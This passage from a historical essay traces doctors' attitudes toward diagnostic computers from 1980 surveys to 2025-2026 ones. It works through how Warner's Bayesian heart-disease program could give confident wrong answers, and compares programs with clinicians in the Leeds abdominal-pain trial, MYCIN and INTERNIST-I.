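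The doctors surveyed were split over Zworykin's hope of extending the physician's memory. Asked whether a program should significantly reduce the technical knowledge a physician has to learn and remember, they gave answers that averaged −0.08 and varied widely. Some evidently wanted the machine's help without giving up the knowledge they would need to check it.

### Who answered

Doctors who go to a computing tutorial are presumably more interested in computers than most, and the tutorial registrants did expect less harm than the comparison group. Averaged over all 17 effects, academic physicians scored 0.55 and private practitioners 0.22. Doctors with extensive computing experience scored 0.63, against 0.24 for those with little or none. A sample with more private practitioners would therefore have seemed more worried. But all these groups averaged above zero, so the makeup of the sample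 probably exaggerated the doctors' confidence rather than creating it.

Teach and Shortliffe were inconsistent about whether their results applied to doctors nationally. They acknowledged in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the whole country, because nearly all their respondents were academics or had academic ties. But in their recommendations they saw "no reason to assume" that a national survey would come out very differently, even though they also pointed out that private practitioners and doctors who did not attend the tutorial represented most of the profession. They were more careful about a question at the end of the form, where 75 per cent of the doctors agreed that medical computing was an area of basic medical research. They suspected that answering the earlier questions had encouraged people to agree.

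They also tested whether teaching would change doctors' minds, as Startsman and Robinson and then Melhorn and colleagues had speculated it would. Half of those who attended the teaching filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. They reported understanding many more computing concepts, but their expectations of harm hardly changed, and their demands rose from an average of 0.44 to 0.72. Ledley and Lusted had wanted doctors to learn the methods behind the machine's advice. In this small group, some learning seems to have made doctors more demanding without reducing their fears.

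Two surveys from 1986 reached doctors with fewer ties to the people building the programs. For *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward the Uses of Computers in Office Practice*, Schneeweiss and Cherewatenko (1986) wrote to 1,987 physicians in Washington, Alaska, Montana and Idaho. They could afford only one mailing and received 614 usable replies (31 per cent). Of those who answered the question, 68 per cent called computer-aided diagnosis useful or very useful, but only 1 per cent were using it. Billing ranked highest for usefulness, at 97 per cent. The researchers thought their respondents were probably biased towards doctors interested in computers. They also asked about usefulness rather than harm, and a doctor can think a program useful and still worry about its mistakes. Because so few doctors used diagnostic programs in these years, their opinions were nearly all forecasts about something they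 had not tried.

Anderson, Jay and colleagues (1986), in *Why doctors don't use computers*, asked about harm more directly in a study of 148 medical students, 141 residents and 644 practising physicians. The physicians recognised that computers could improve care but worried about government and hospital control, threats to privacy, and legal and ethical problems. Much the same worries ranked near the top at Stanford, so the order there was probably not peculiar to one medical school. All three groups were uncertain how computers would affect the doctor's traditional role, and the practising physicians were the most concerned about this. That fits a fear of losing standing, since they had more of it to lose.

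### The same worries in 2025 and 2026

In Britain, the Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025) drew on a survey of 2,108 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), 28 per cent of whom used AI tools in their clinical practice. Among non-users, 89 per cent were concerned about professional liability and 83 per cent about clinical errors. Among users, the figures were 80 per cent and about 70 per cent. *AI*, a Nuffield Trust article on the same research, adds that the researchers heard worries about clinicians losing skills, and about GPs missing errors that AI had introduced and then being held responsible for the harm. The Stanford questionnaire had not asked about missed errors.

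The surveys asked different questions, so they do not show that fear of error has grown enormously since 1980. Teach and Shortliffe asked doctors how likely a harm was, whereas the British researchers asked doctors whether they were concerned about it, and a doctor can be very concerned about a harm he thinks unlikely. The machines have also changed. The most common use among the British GPs was writing up notes, and only 28 per cent of the users had AI help with clinical decisions.

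Concern about legal responsibility has persisted through all these changes. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) questioned 632 eye, skin and radiology specialists in Australia and New Zealand in 2019, and they ranked liability for machine error second among their concerns. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), physicians ranked seven kinds of regulation by how much each would increase their trust in AI. Clear rules on liability came first, followed by monitoring of tools already in use, including reports of harm, and then more oversight by bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1980 the doctors' leading expectation had been more government control. The difference does not necessarily mean that doctors changed their minds, because the earlier question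 concerned control of physicians and the later one concerned control of the tools.

Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, asked doctors in Germany whom they would hold responsible for a wrong diagnosis involving AI. Respondents could name more than one party; 63 per cent named physicians, 57 per cent the manufacturers and 37 per cent the hospitals. Three-quarters were concerned that AI decisions lacked transparency, much as the Stanford doctors had wanted explanations. However, the survey ran between February 2021 and January 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. The researchers recruited through professional societies and mailing lists, and 95 per cent of the 498 respondents were interested in AI.

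Doctors may have become less forgiving of inaccuracy. In 2019, four-fifths of the specialists whom Scheetz and colleagues surveyed thought that a program supporting diagnosis should outperform the average specialist, whereas Teach and Shortliffe had advised designers that physicians would accept one as good as a human expert. But a doctor could want a program to beat the average specialist and still agree with the Stanford doctors that it needn't be perfect. The 2019 survey also had response rates of only 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the specialty.

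In almost every survey that compares them, doctors who use computers worry less than those who don't. *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers* reports 471 replies from 846 senior hospital doctors in the early 1990s, and non-users took the more negative view, as they did at Stanford and among the British GPs. Heinrichs and colleagues concluded that concerns diminish with familiarity, but the less worried doctors may simply have been the first to try computers. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to question the same doctors before and after they started using computers. If experience does reassure doctors, it may be because the machine is reliable or because they have stopped noticing its mistakes.

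The American Medical Association has now asked physicians specifically about loss of skill, and 88 per cent of the 1,163 who answered had at least mild concern. Seventy per cent were somewhat or very concerned about current students and residents losing skills, but only 28 per cent about losing their own. The gap may be realistic, since an experienced doctor has had years of practice without the machine. The wording about "loss" also doesn't distinguish losing a skill from never having learned it. Thirty-five per cent of doctors early in their careers were concerned about their own skills, against 21 per cent of those with over 30 years in practice. But the 28 per cent could be too low even if every answer was honest, because people are poor judges of their own decline. A doctor who no longer reads scans unaided has few chances to discover that he has become worse at it.

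## How a correct calculation can give a wrong diagnosis that looks right

A diagnostic program can give a wrong answer while the machine is working perfectly, so errors were possible even if the Stanford doctors were right that malfunctions were unlikely to make such programs unreliable. An early program for congenital heart disease (malformations of the heart present from birth) shows how this can happen. Homer Warner and other physicians developed it at the Latter-day Saints Hospital in Salt Lake City. Its calculations are easy to follow because *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, published by Warner, Toronto and colleagues in 1961, gives the formula and the full table of figures behind it.

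### Warner's program

A physician examined the patient and ticked findings on a checklist of 50, which covered age, complaints, heart murmurs and features of the ECG. An operator transferred the ticks to a punched card. The computer then calculated a probability for each of 33 disease categories and printed those above 1 per cent. One category was "normal", because a tenth of the patients doctors sent to the laboratory had nothing wrong with their hearts.

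The table had a row for each disease. The first number was the disease's incidence among the laboratory's patients, and the others showed how often each finding occurred in patients with that disease. For example, the row for atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, contained 0.02 for mild cyanosis, a blueness of the skin caused by too little oxygen in the blood. This meant that two in every 100 patients with the defect had mild cyanosis.

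Warner and colleagues took these figures from published work and from the records of 1,035 patients. For rare defects, they estimated the figures from how the malformation ought to affect the heart. Seven years later, in *Computer Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1968), Veasy, Warner and Toronto acknowledged that most of the figures were what they had considered "logical and consistent" with their experience and understanding of the disorders. The table did not show which figures were counted frequencies and which were educated guesses.

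### Bayes' rule and the short cut

Let y₁, y₂ and so on up to y₃₃ stand for the diseases, and let x stand for everything the physician found in one patient. The rule needs two kinds of number for each disease:

- P(y₁) is the incidence of disease 1 in the clinic.
- P(x | y₁) is the share of patients with disease 1 who have the findings x. The upright bar means "given".

The doctor wants P(y₁ | x), the probability of disease 1 given the findings. Bayes' rule gives it as

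P(y₁ | x) = P(y₁) × P(x | y₁) ÷ [P(y₁) × P(x | y₁) + P(y₂) × P(x | y₂) + … + P(y₃₃) × P(x | y₃₃)]

The part before the division sign is the share of all patients who have both disease 1 and these findings. The sum in brackets is the share who have these findings with any disease on the list. If 100 patients have the findings and 60 of them have disease 1, the answer is 0.60. This calculation is correct as long as every patient has exactly one of the listed diseases.

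P(x | y₁) is hard to estimate because hardly any two patients have exactly the same findings. Spicer (1980), in *Test reduction*, calculated that the modest set of findings the Leeds team used for abdominal pain could produce about 10¹⁷ patterns. The world then held about 4 × 10⁹ people, so nobody could count how often each pattern occurred.

Warner and colleagues therefore counted or estimated the frequency of each finding separately and multiplied the results. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the individual findings, then

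P(x | y₁) = P(x₁ | y₁) × P(x₂ | y₁) × P(x₃ | y₁)

and so on for the rest. When a finding is absent, the formula uses 1 minus its frequency. This matters because the absence of a finding can be strong evidence. In one man over 20, the program favoured tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of several defects, when it used only the findings he had. When it also used the findings he lacked, it gave a probability of 0.83 to pulmonary stenosis, a narrowing of the outlet to the lungs, and surgery later confirmed that he had it.

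Multiplying the probabilities of findings is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with a given disease. Suppose half of its patients are breathless and half are tired. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 gives a quarter as the share with both symptoms. If the same patients have both, the true share is half, so the formula is wrong by a factor of two with only two findings.

The 1961 paper said that two findings could occur together across the clinic as a whole, because one disease tends to produce both, without breaking the assumption of independence. This is right because the formula deals with each disease separately. But the paper required only that neither finding directly cause the other, which is too weak. Breathlessness and tiredness may both depend on how severe a defect is, and they would then occur together among patients with that defect even if neither caused the other.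 By 1968 Veasy and colleagues stated plainly that independence within each disease was an assumption.

### The two-disease example

An appendix to the 1961 paper works through a clinic with only two diseases and three findings:

| | Incidence | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease 1 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Disease 2 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A patient has findings 1 and 3 but not finding 2. The products are

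- Disease 1: 0.23 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) × 0.6 = 0.00414
- Disease 2: 0.77 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.2464

Dividing the second value by the sum of the two gives disease 2 a probability of 0.984 in the paper, or 0.983 with exact rounding. Among 1,000 such patients, about 250 would have this pattern, and all but four of them would have disease 2.

The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of missing diseases are not in Warner's paper. They apply its formula to the same small table. A new patient has findings 2 and 3 but not finding 1:

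- Disease 1: 0.23 × (1 − 0.1) × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.08694
- Disease 2: 0.77 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0154

Disease 1 now gets 0.08694 ÷ 0.10234, or 0.85. This is correct if the table is right and the findings are independent. The next table shows what the program would print for this patient after three different faults.

| Situation | Program's figure for disease 1 | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.85 | 0.85 |
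| Finding 2 counted twice | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Clinic where disease 1 has incidence 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Patient has a disease missing from the list | 0.85 | The patient doesn't have disease 1 |

### One finding under two names

Suppose the checklist includes finding 2 twice under different names, perhaps because one doctor wrote "tires easily" and another added "poor stamina". The physician honestly ticks both. The formula then multiplies by 0.7 again for disease 1 and by 0.2 again for disease 2, which gives 0.060858 and 0.00308. The probability of disease 1 rises from 0.85 to 0.95, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

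Hall and Round (1990), in *Bayes Theorem for the Clinician*, made the same point about laboratory tests. If two tests are positive in exactly the same patients, the second adds no information but still increases the calculated odds. They suggested statistical methods for shrinking the exaggerated result, but thought these were usually unnecessary when there were only a few tests.

Complete duplicates are fairly easy to remove, but partial overlap is more common and harder to see. Spicer studied patients with abdominal pain at Northwick Park Hospital in London, using the severity of the pain, whether it was getting worse, and whether there was guarding (a tensing of the abdominal muscles). These three findings gave only eight possible patterns, so he could count each one directly. He regarded the findings as independent, and for the pattern he chose as an illustration, multiplication gave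 frequencies close to the counted ones. But he warned that adding rigidity of the abdomen would break the assumption of independence, since some clinicians did not distinguish it from guarding.

Spicer's published figures allow a check that he did not print. For patients with no guarding and severe pain that was getting better, direct counting gives a 0.66 probability of needing admission, while multiplying the separate frequencies gives 0.48. A doctor who followed the more likely outcome would admit the patient on the first figure and send him home on the second. Spicer marked this decision as doubtful, and his frequencies imply that only about 14 patients had the pattern, so the counted figure is unreliable too. Developers had to choose between counting patterns in very few patients and multiplying the frequencies of findings that might not be independent.

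Spicer defended the short cut, reporting that it gave very useful results in practice even when the assumption was "quite untrue". Users mostly wanted the diseases in the right order, and the order can be right even when the probabilities are wrong. Disease 1 ranks first at both 0.85 and 0.95. But a surgeon might operate at 0.95 and order another test at 0.85, so he would need an accurate probability. The order can also be wrong. In the clinic where disease 1 has a correct probability of 0.37, counting finding 2 twice raises it to 0.67 and puts the wrong disease first.

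### A different mix of patients

The same program might then be used in a clinic where only 3 per cent of patients have disease 1 and the other 97 per cent have disease 2. The findings are as common within each disease as before. Among 1,000 patients, about 11 with disease 1 and 19 with disease 2 will have the same findings as the new patient. The correct probability of disease 1 is therefore 0.37, and disease 2 is the better diagnosis. A program that still has 0.23 in its table as the proportion of patients with disease 1 will print a probability of 0.85 for that disease.

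Warner and colleagues recognised that disease incidence and patients' ages would vary between laboratories, but they expected the frequency of each finding within a disease to be the same everywhere. That was optimistic, because a hospital that receives sicker patients may see more findings in the same disease, and doctors may disagree about what counts as a loud murmur. Veasy and colleagues later reported that another researcher had compared the original table with a small series of his own patients and found the method workable, though some of the figures differed.

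The assumed mix of diseases could be wrong even if the program was never moved elsewhere. Toronto, Veasy and Warner, in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, tested it in 1963 on 74 patients from their own laboratory. The program's table listed an incidence of 0.100 for "normal" and 0.081 for atrial septal defect. In the 128 observations by the two more experienced physicians, the incidences at follow-up were 0.317 and 0.182. Some patients appear twice in those observations and the series was small, so the true gap may have been smaller. A review of 637 cases nonetheless led the team to raise the figure for atrial septal defect to 0.160, almost double the original.

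The findings partly compensated for the bad starting figure, bringing the program's average probability for "normal" to 0.241. The physicians' estimates averaged 0.242, so they missed normal hearts about as often. The laboratory could correct its table because cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart to take measurements, gave a diagnosis independent of the program. Without such a check, new cases could have perpetuated old errors, as Ledley and Lusted had warned.

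Some patients fell outside the original population. The youngest age group on the checklist began at one month. In his Yale medical thesis, *A statistical model for the diagnosis of neonatal heart disease*, Fisher (1976) pointed out that this left out newborns, in whom the most serious malformations become apparent. He made a new table for them, and his program was right in 52 to 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 80 per cent for clinicians. Correcting errors in the table raised the program's accuracy to 75 per cent. The formula's accuracy evidently did not carry over from one age group to another but depended on the new figures.

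### A disease missing from the list

The third fault comes from the division at the end. Suppose the new patient has a third disease that isn't in the table. The program still compares only diseases 1 and 2, and still prints 0.85 and 0.15. These probabilities add up to 1 because the program divides the figure for each disease by the sum of the two figures.

Even strong evidence for the missing disease may not change the result. If the patient also has a fourth finding, which occurs in almost everyone with the missing disease but in only one in 1,000 patients with either disease on the list, both products become 1,000 times smaller. Their ratio stays the same, so Disease 1 keeps its probability of 0.85. The sum of the products falls from about 0.1 to 0.0001, which would suggest that the patient fitted neither disease, but the program discards that sum after dividing by it. Printing the sum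 would have helped only partly. With 50 findings, nearly every patient's exact combination is rare, so a doctor would also need to know what sum was usual.

Combinations of defects cause the same problem. Veasy and colleagues explained that neither pulmonary stenosis nor atrial septal defect produces cyanosis alone, though the two together can. If the table listed them only separately, no entry would fit well for a blue patient with both, so the team had to enter the combination as a separate disease. They called their 1968 list "obviously incomplete". It omitted, for example, corrected transposition, a rare rearrangement of the heart's chambers and great arteries, which the 1961 list had included.

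Doctors also overlook diseases, which is why Ledley and Lusted had wanted a computer. But a puzzled doctor can say that no diagnosis fits. Warner's program didn't have that option, because its categories included a normal heart but not an unknown disease.

### Whether the probabilities "will be correct"

Warner and colleagues wrote that, with a correct table and accurate observations of the patient, "the calculated probabilities will be correct". Their reason was that the formula came directly from the definition of conditional probability. Any test of the program's accuracy therefore tested the table, not the equation.

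This is true of Bayes' rule itself, which Spicer stressed is "quite unaffected" by correlations between findings if one can estimate how often each whole pattern occurs. It isn't true of the version that multiplies the separate frequencies of the findings. In the example of the finding with two names, the answer of 0.95 is wrong even though every number in the table is correct, the physician observes the patient accurately, and the computer multiplies without error. The claim also holds only if the list of diseases is complete and no two occur together, unless their combination has its own entry.

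A team that mistakenly believes only the table can be wrong will adjust the table when results are bad, and may never question the multiplication.

Warner's team did, however, warn that double counting redundant findings would cause an "unreal increase" in the probability of diseases in which those findings were common, and a falsely low probability when the findings were absent. Because clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, occurred in the same patients as severe cyanosis, they made it part of the definition of severe cyanosis rather than a separate item on the checklist. They used a special procedure for findings that exclude one another, such as the three age groups. They advised avoiding findings that invariably occurred together, but pairs that only tended to occur together could pass this test.

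The team was equally careful about subjective findings. The man with pulmonary stenosis had said he was breathless when lying flat, which is unusual in that disease. Without this complaint, the probability of pulmonary stenosis would have been 0.97 instead of 0.83. The later program dropped five findings, including chest pain, fainting and tiring easily. The team suspected that these harmed the diagnosis as often as they helped, because physicians could not judge them reliably and the figures for them were poor.

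The program's diagnoses depended heavily on accurate observation. In the 1963 test, Toronto and colleagues found that the program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.73 when it used an experienced children's cardiologist's checklists, but only 0.50 when it used a trainee's. The trainee saw more of the patients, so the two groups were not identical, but the researchers concluded that he had made errors in recognising the signs.

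### What the doctor saw

The printout listed diseases, each with a probability, whether the table was right or wrong. Veasy and colleagues describe one message for bad input, "symptom error", which appeared if a doctor ticked two findings that could not both be true, such as mild and severe cyanosis. A doctor who misidentified a murmur, or used the program in the wrong clinic, got the usual list with no error message.

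The team let a doctor express some doubt about a finding by grading it from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.5 removed it from the calculation. If he graded finding 2 at 0.6 in the new patient, the probability of disease 1 would fall from 0.85 to 0.66. Veasy and colleagues reported that grading lowered the probability of the correct diagnosis and lengthened the list, as it should when the evidence is uncertain. But the doctor could grade only what he had observed, so he could not express doubt about a frequency in the table or about the independence of two findings.

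Doctors could not reliably detect a fault by looking at the answer either. Toronto and colleagues published a sample case of a baby with mild cyanosis, a loud second heart sound and a murmur. The program gave a probability of 0.56 to transposition, in which the two great arteries are attached to the wrong sides of the heart. The baby actually had truncus arteriosus, in which a single artery leaves the heart, and the program gave that 0.11. The calculation may still have been correct, since a diagnosis with a probability of 0.56 should be wrong 44 times in 100. A single diagnosis, right or wrong, can't show whether the probabilities are faulty.

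The fault shows only across many patients. Among 100 patients with the same findings as the new patient, 85 will have disease 1, but a program that counts finding 2 twice will give each of them a 0.95 probability of having it. The doctor will see the leading diagnosis confirmed 85 times, which looks like success, and he is unlikely to notice that it failed 15 times instead of the five the program's figure implied. To notice, he would have to keep every printout and compare it with the final diagnosis, and in a busy clinic these patients would arrive months apart, mixed with hundreds of others.

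In their 1961 paper, Warner and colleagues tested the program on 36 cases. Its leading diagnosis matched the final one at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists who had the same information, but Warner and colleagues admitted that 36 cases were too few to establish its accuracy. They added that, in retrospect, the program's list often seemed "more logical" to the cardiologists than the lists they had written themselves. The program's lists may have been better reasoned, but a list can also seem logical because it has a number beside each disease.

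A later check was also poorly suited to finding these faults. Veasy and colleagues entered a textbook set of findings for each of the 33 categories, and the expected diagnosis came first every time. But the same team had chosen those findings and compiled the table, so the test could not expose any mistaken belief the team held.

Critics in artificial intelligence objected that the pure form of Bayes' rule needed an impossible number of figures, and that the only way around this was to make "absurd" assumptions of independence, as Charniak (1983) summarised in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*. Gammerman and Thatcher, in *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence*, avoided the assumption using hospital records of abdominal pain, but noted that most methods at the time still relied on it. Bayesian networks, which came into use in the 1980s, let a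 developer specify which findings depend on which. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, describes their use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. These networks reduce double counting where the developer has specified the right connections, but they don't correct an old incidence figure or supply a missing disease.

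Warner's team also used the program for teaching. They thought its answers would give students an "objective, reproducible standard" for checking their own deductions, and reported that the students were enthusiastic. A follow-up paper, *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964), suggested that the physicians in the study had become more accurate partly through preparing data for the computer and seeing its diagnoses. If so, the program was improving their skill. But a student who answers 0.85, sees 0.95 on the printout and changes his answer to match has learned the program's mistake, and will be less likely to notice it next time.

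## Doctors and programs compared on the same cases

A program that counts one finding twice, or leaves a disease off its list, may still make fewer mistakes than a doctor. The only way to find out is to test both on the same patients. By the 1950s researchers had begun to measure how often experienced doctors were wrong, which made it plausible that the program would make fewer mistakes.

### X-ray readers and Meehl's review

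In the 1940s American researchers wanted to know which kind of chest X-ray was best for screening large numbers of people for tuberculosis. The statistician Jacob Yerushalmy worked with a group of radiologists and chest specialists who X-rayed 1,256 people by four methods. Five experienced readers then read the films independently. The results depended more on who read the films than on which method was used.

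L. Henry Garland, a San Francisco radiologist who worked with Yerushalmy on later studies, made the results widely known. A reader missed about 30 per cent of the films that showed disease and reported disease in about 2 per cent of those that didn't. In other tests, readers compared two films of the same patient, taken some time apart, and judged whether the tuberculosis had improved or worsened. Two readers disagreed on about a third of the pairs, and a reader who saw the same pair again contradicted his first judgment about a fifth of the time.

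The disagreements are better evidence of error than the miss rates. To count misses, someone must first decide which films truly show disease, but if two readers give opposite answers about the same film, at least one of them is wrong. Computers looked like a remedy because they give the same answer whenever they get the same data, but the early diagnostic programs could not read films. A doctor had to read them, and any shadow he missed was also missing from the program's data.

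Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked whether people or formulas were better at combining data already collected. For *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, that compared the two methods' predictions for the same people. The outcomes predicted included success in training, reoffending by prisoners on parole, and recovery from psychosis. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Even when the two did equally well, the formula had a practical advantage because a clerk could apply it.

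Clinicians replied that they knew things about a patient that no formula included. Meehl himself gave the best-known example: a formula might be right to give a man a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a given night, but anyone who knew he had just broken his leg should ignore it. This is a good reason to let clinicians overrule a formula, provided they can tell a decisive fact from a hunch. Suppose a formula is right about 90 people in 100, and a clinician overrules it for 20 of the 100. If he corrects five errors but changes 15 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy falls to 80 per cent.

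Meehl's studies were mostly about predicting what people would do later rather than diagnosing disease, so a surgeon could reasonably say that they had little bearing on appendicitis.

### Abdominal pain in Leeds

The best-known comparison in medicine, published in April 1972, was run by the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds. They chose acute abdominal pain because it was common and because seven categories covered more than 95 per cent of the patients. Surgeons diagnosed it mainly from symptoms and physical signs, and an operation often revealed the answer soon afterwards. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a later commentary by Hasman, explains that the team first checked whether different clinicians understood each item in the same way. The team left out the items that clinicians interpreted differently and defined the rest precisely, precautions that Yerushalmy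 and Garland had shown to be necessary.

From 1 January to 1 December 1971, the team followed emergency patients on one surgical unit at the General Infirmary whose abdominal pain had begun within a week of admission. Patients had to be able to give a history, which ruled out a two-week-old baby and an unconscious patient. The team also excluded one patient whose diagnosis of appendicitis the surgeons still doubted after operating, which left 304 patients.

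A registrar, a surgeon partway through specialist training, questioned and examined the patient. The team entered the findings from this first examination into the computer, which used Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each category. The category with the highest probability counted as the program's diagnosis. The surgeons did not see it, so it could not affect how they treated the patient. Meanwhile, the team recorded one main diagnosis from each doctor who saw the patient.

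Surgeons established most of the final diagnoses by operating. Occasionally a blood test was enough, as when a very high level of the enzyme amylase indicated pancreatitis. If no cause was apparent and the patient recovered, or if surgeons operated and found nothing, the team recorded "non-specific abdominal pain". This category, which also included a few conditions that needed no surgery, accounted for 149 of the 304 patients. Another 85 had appendicitis.

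| Source of the diagnosis | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Doctor who admitted the patient | 44.8% |
| House surgeon (a newly qualified doctor), 266 cases | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The registrar's score is the closest comparison to the program's, because the program used his findings. The senior clinicians had an advantage over the program, since they often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs were clearer. The admitting doctors' low score is partly unfair to them, because they saw patients earliest and nobody counted their diagnoses of the many others they had sent home.

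The program did particularly well at separating appendicitis from non-specific pain, which needed no operation. It identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis, while the senior clinicians identified 75. It wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in six patients with non-specific pain, compared with 27 for the senior clinicians. The team calculated that a surgeon who had followed the program "slavishly" would have performed six negative laparotomies instead of the twenty-odd that took place. The team also claimed that he would not have delayed surgery in any case of appendicitis, although the program had missed one. The surgeons actually observed six patients with appendicitis for more than eight hours before deciding to operate.

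These calculations treat a diagnosis as a decision to operate, but a surgeon may have good reason to separate them. He may diagnose appendicitis in a doubtful case because a ruptured appendix is more dangerous than an unnecessary operation. The Leeds group saw hints of such caution when it sent 12 artificial case histories to clinicians and to medical secretaries and technicians. Most people in both groups chose the intended diagnosis, but the secretaries and technicians were more confident, perhaps because they had never faced the consequences of being wrong. Caution could explain the 27 false alarms on the ward, but not why the senior clinicians also missed ten patients who did have appendicitis.

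Chance is an unlikely explanation for the program's lead. The program was wrong about 25 patients and the senior clinicians about 62, and the team reported a chi-squared statistic of 15.73, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 10,000. The published value matches

(62 − 25)² ÷ (62 + 25) = 37² ÷ 87 = 15.7

This calculation is right for two diagnoses of the same patients if the program and the surgeon never misdiagnosed the same patient. They probably did in some cases. Those shared errors don't show which was more accurate, so they are left out of the denominator, and the statistic rises. With ten shared errors it would be 37² ÷ 67, or 20.4. The evidence that the program was more accurate on this unit was therefore at least as strong as the team reported.

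Better frequencies could not have prevented ten of the program's 25 failures. In two cases the clinicians could not agree on the findings, so the team had nothing to enter. The other eight patients had conditions outside the program's main categories, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst or a perforated cancer of the bowel. If the team had left out these ten cases, it could have reported an accuracy of 94.9 per cent. It preferred the lower figure because no one can guarantee that every patient on a real ward has a disease in those categories.

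The team was less careful about what a doctor would see when the program was wrong. The program gave the correct disease an average probability of 84.7 per cent, and the team took this to mean that the right answer was usually second on the list when it wasn't first. That doesn't follow, because the average would also be 84.7 per cent if the program had given the right disease 92.3 per cent in each of its 279 successes and zero in each of its 25 failures. A surgeon is much more likely to notice an error if the right disease appears just below the wrong one than if it has a probability near zero, and the average is consistent with either.

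### Counted cases and remembered ones

The Leeds result did not show why the program had done better than the doctors. The program had a formula for combining the findings, but it also had frequencies counted from past patients, which no surgeon knows from memory. A second trial, published that November, separated the effects of the two. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) reports on 472 patients diagnosed by computer twice, once using data from 600 earlier patients and once using probabilities estimated by six clinicians. According to Rogers and colleagues, accuracy was 91.1 per cent with the recorded data and 82.2 per cent with the estimates, a difference of about 42 patients.

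This is the most direct test from the period of statistics against experience. The patients and the formula were the same, so the difference came from the numbers put into the formula. With clinicians' estimates, the program's accuracy was only slightly above the 79.6 per cent that senior clinicians had achieved without it. This suggests that most of the program's advantage in the April trial came from counting cases and only a little from the mathematics, though the comparison is rough because the two groups of patients differed.

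However, the trial was narrower than a comparison of a doctor's experience with a machine. The six clinicians did not examine the 472 patients for the trial, and they had to express what they knew as percentages, which they would hardly ever do on a ward. A surgeon might recognise appendicitis well but guess badly how many patients with it have vomited. Suppes's point that doctors know more than they can put into rules applies here too. The trial does show that the clinicians' experience was a poor source of figures for a program.

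In *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis*, Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969) blamed the small influence of diagnostic computing on the lack of large, easily retrievable records, and proposed using physicians' own probability estimates instead. Later results conflicted. Rogers and colleagues cite work by Birk's group in which accuracy was 84 per cent with medical records and under 70 per cent with physicians' opinions. They also cite a 1971 study by Gustafson's group in which estimates performed as well as counted frequencies and took less time and money to collect. The 1969 proposal included the phrase "appropriately obtained", which may be important because different ways of questioning a doctor can produce quite different numbers.

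The Leeds group also directly tested how well people combine data, using patterns instead of patients. Eleven clinicians and 11 other people of similar intellectual ability tried to recognise patterns of different sizes. The two groups performed about equally well, and both rapidly became less accurate as the patterns grew, while the computer became more accurate. Ledley and Lusted had worried mainly about doctors forgetting diseases. In this experiment people did worse with more information even when they had nothing to remember, which makes it likely that a long list of findings overwhelms doctors as well as helping them. But abstract patterns have none of the medical meaning that might help a clinician decide which findings to ignore.

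### Expert systems against experts

The builders of expert systems had drawn on specialists' knowledge, so they needed to show that the resulting programs were useful. Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in 1979 on ten patients with meningitis. For each patient they collected drug recommendations from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, three less experienced people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight specialists from elsewhere judged every recommendation without knowing that any came from a computer. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five Stanford specialists.

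Concealing the source mattered because a judge who dislikes or admires computers may mark the same prescription differently. MYCIN received 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the best specialist received 50. With only ten patients, that lead is too small to show that MYCIN was better, and it is safer to conclude that its advice was about as acceptable as a specialist's. Nobody's recommendations satisfied the judges much more than three-fifths of the time, so experts on meningitis disagreed with one another, as Garland had found that readers of X-rays did. Approval from other specialists also does not show that a treatment would cure the patient.

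INTERNIST-I, the Pittsburgh program, had a much wider task. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, report that it stored more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, and estimate that it covered 70 to 75 per cent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Specialists and students had scored each finding in a disease's profile for how strongly it suggested the disease and how often it occurred in that disease. A third score rated how much any finding needed an explanation. The program added points for findings that fitted a disease and subtracted points for expected findings that were absent and for present ones that the disease did not explain. When the leading disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, the program accepted it, set aside the findings it explained, and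 started again with the rest. It could not withdraw a diagnosis after accepting it.

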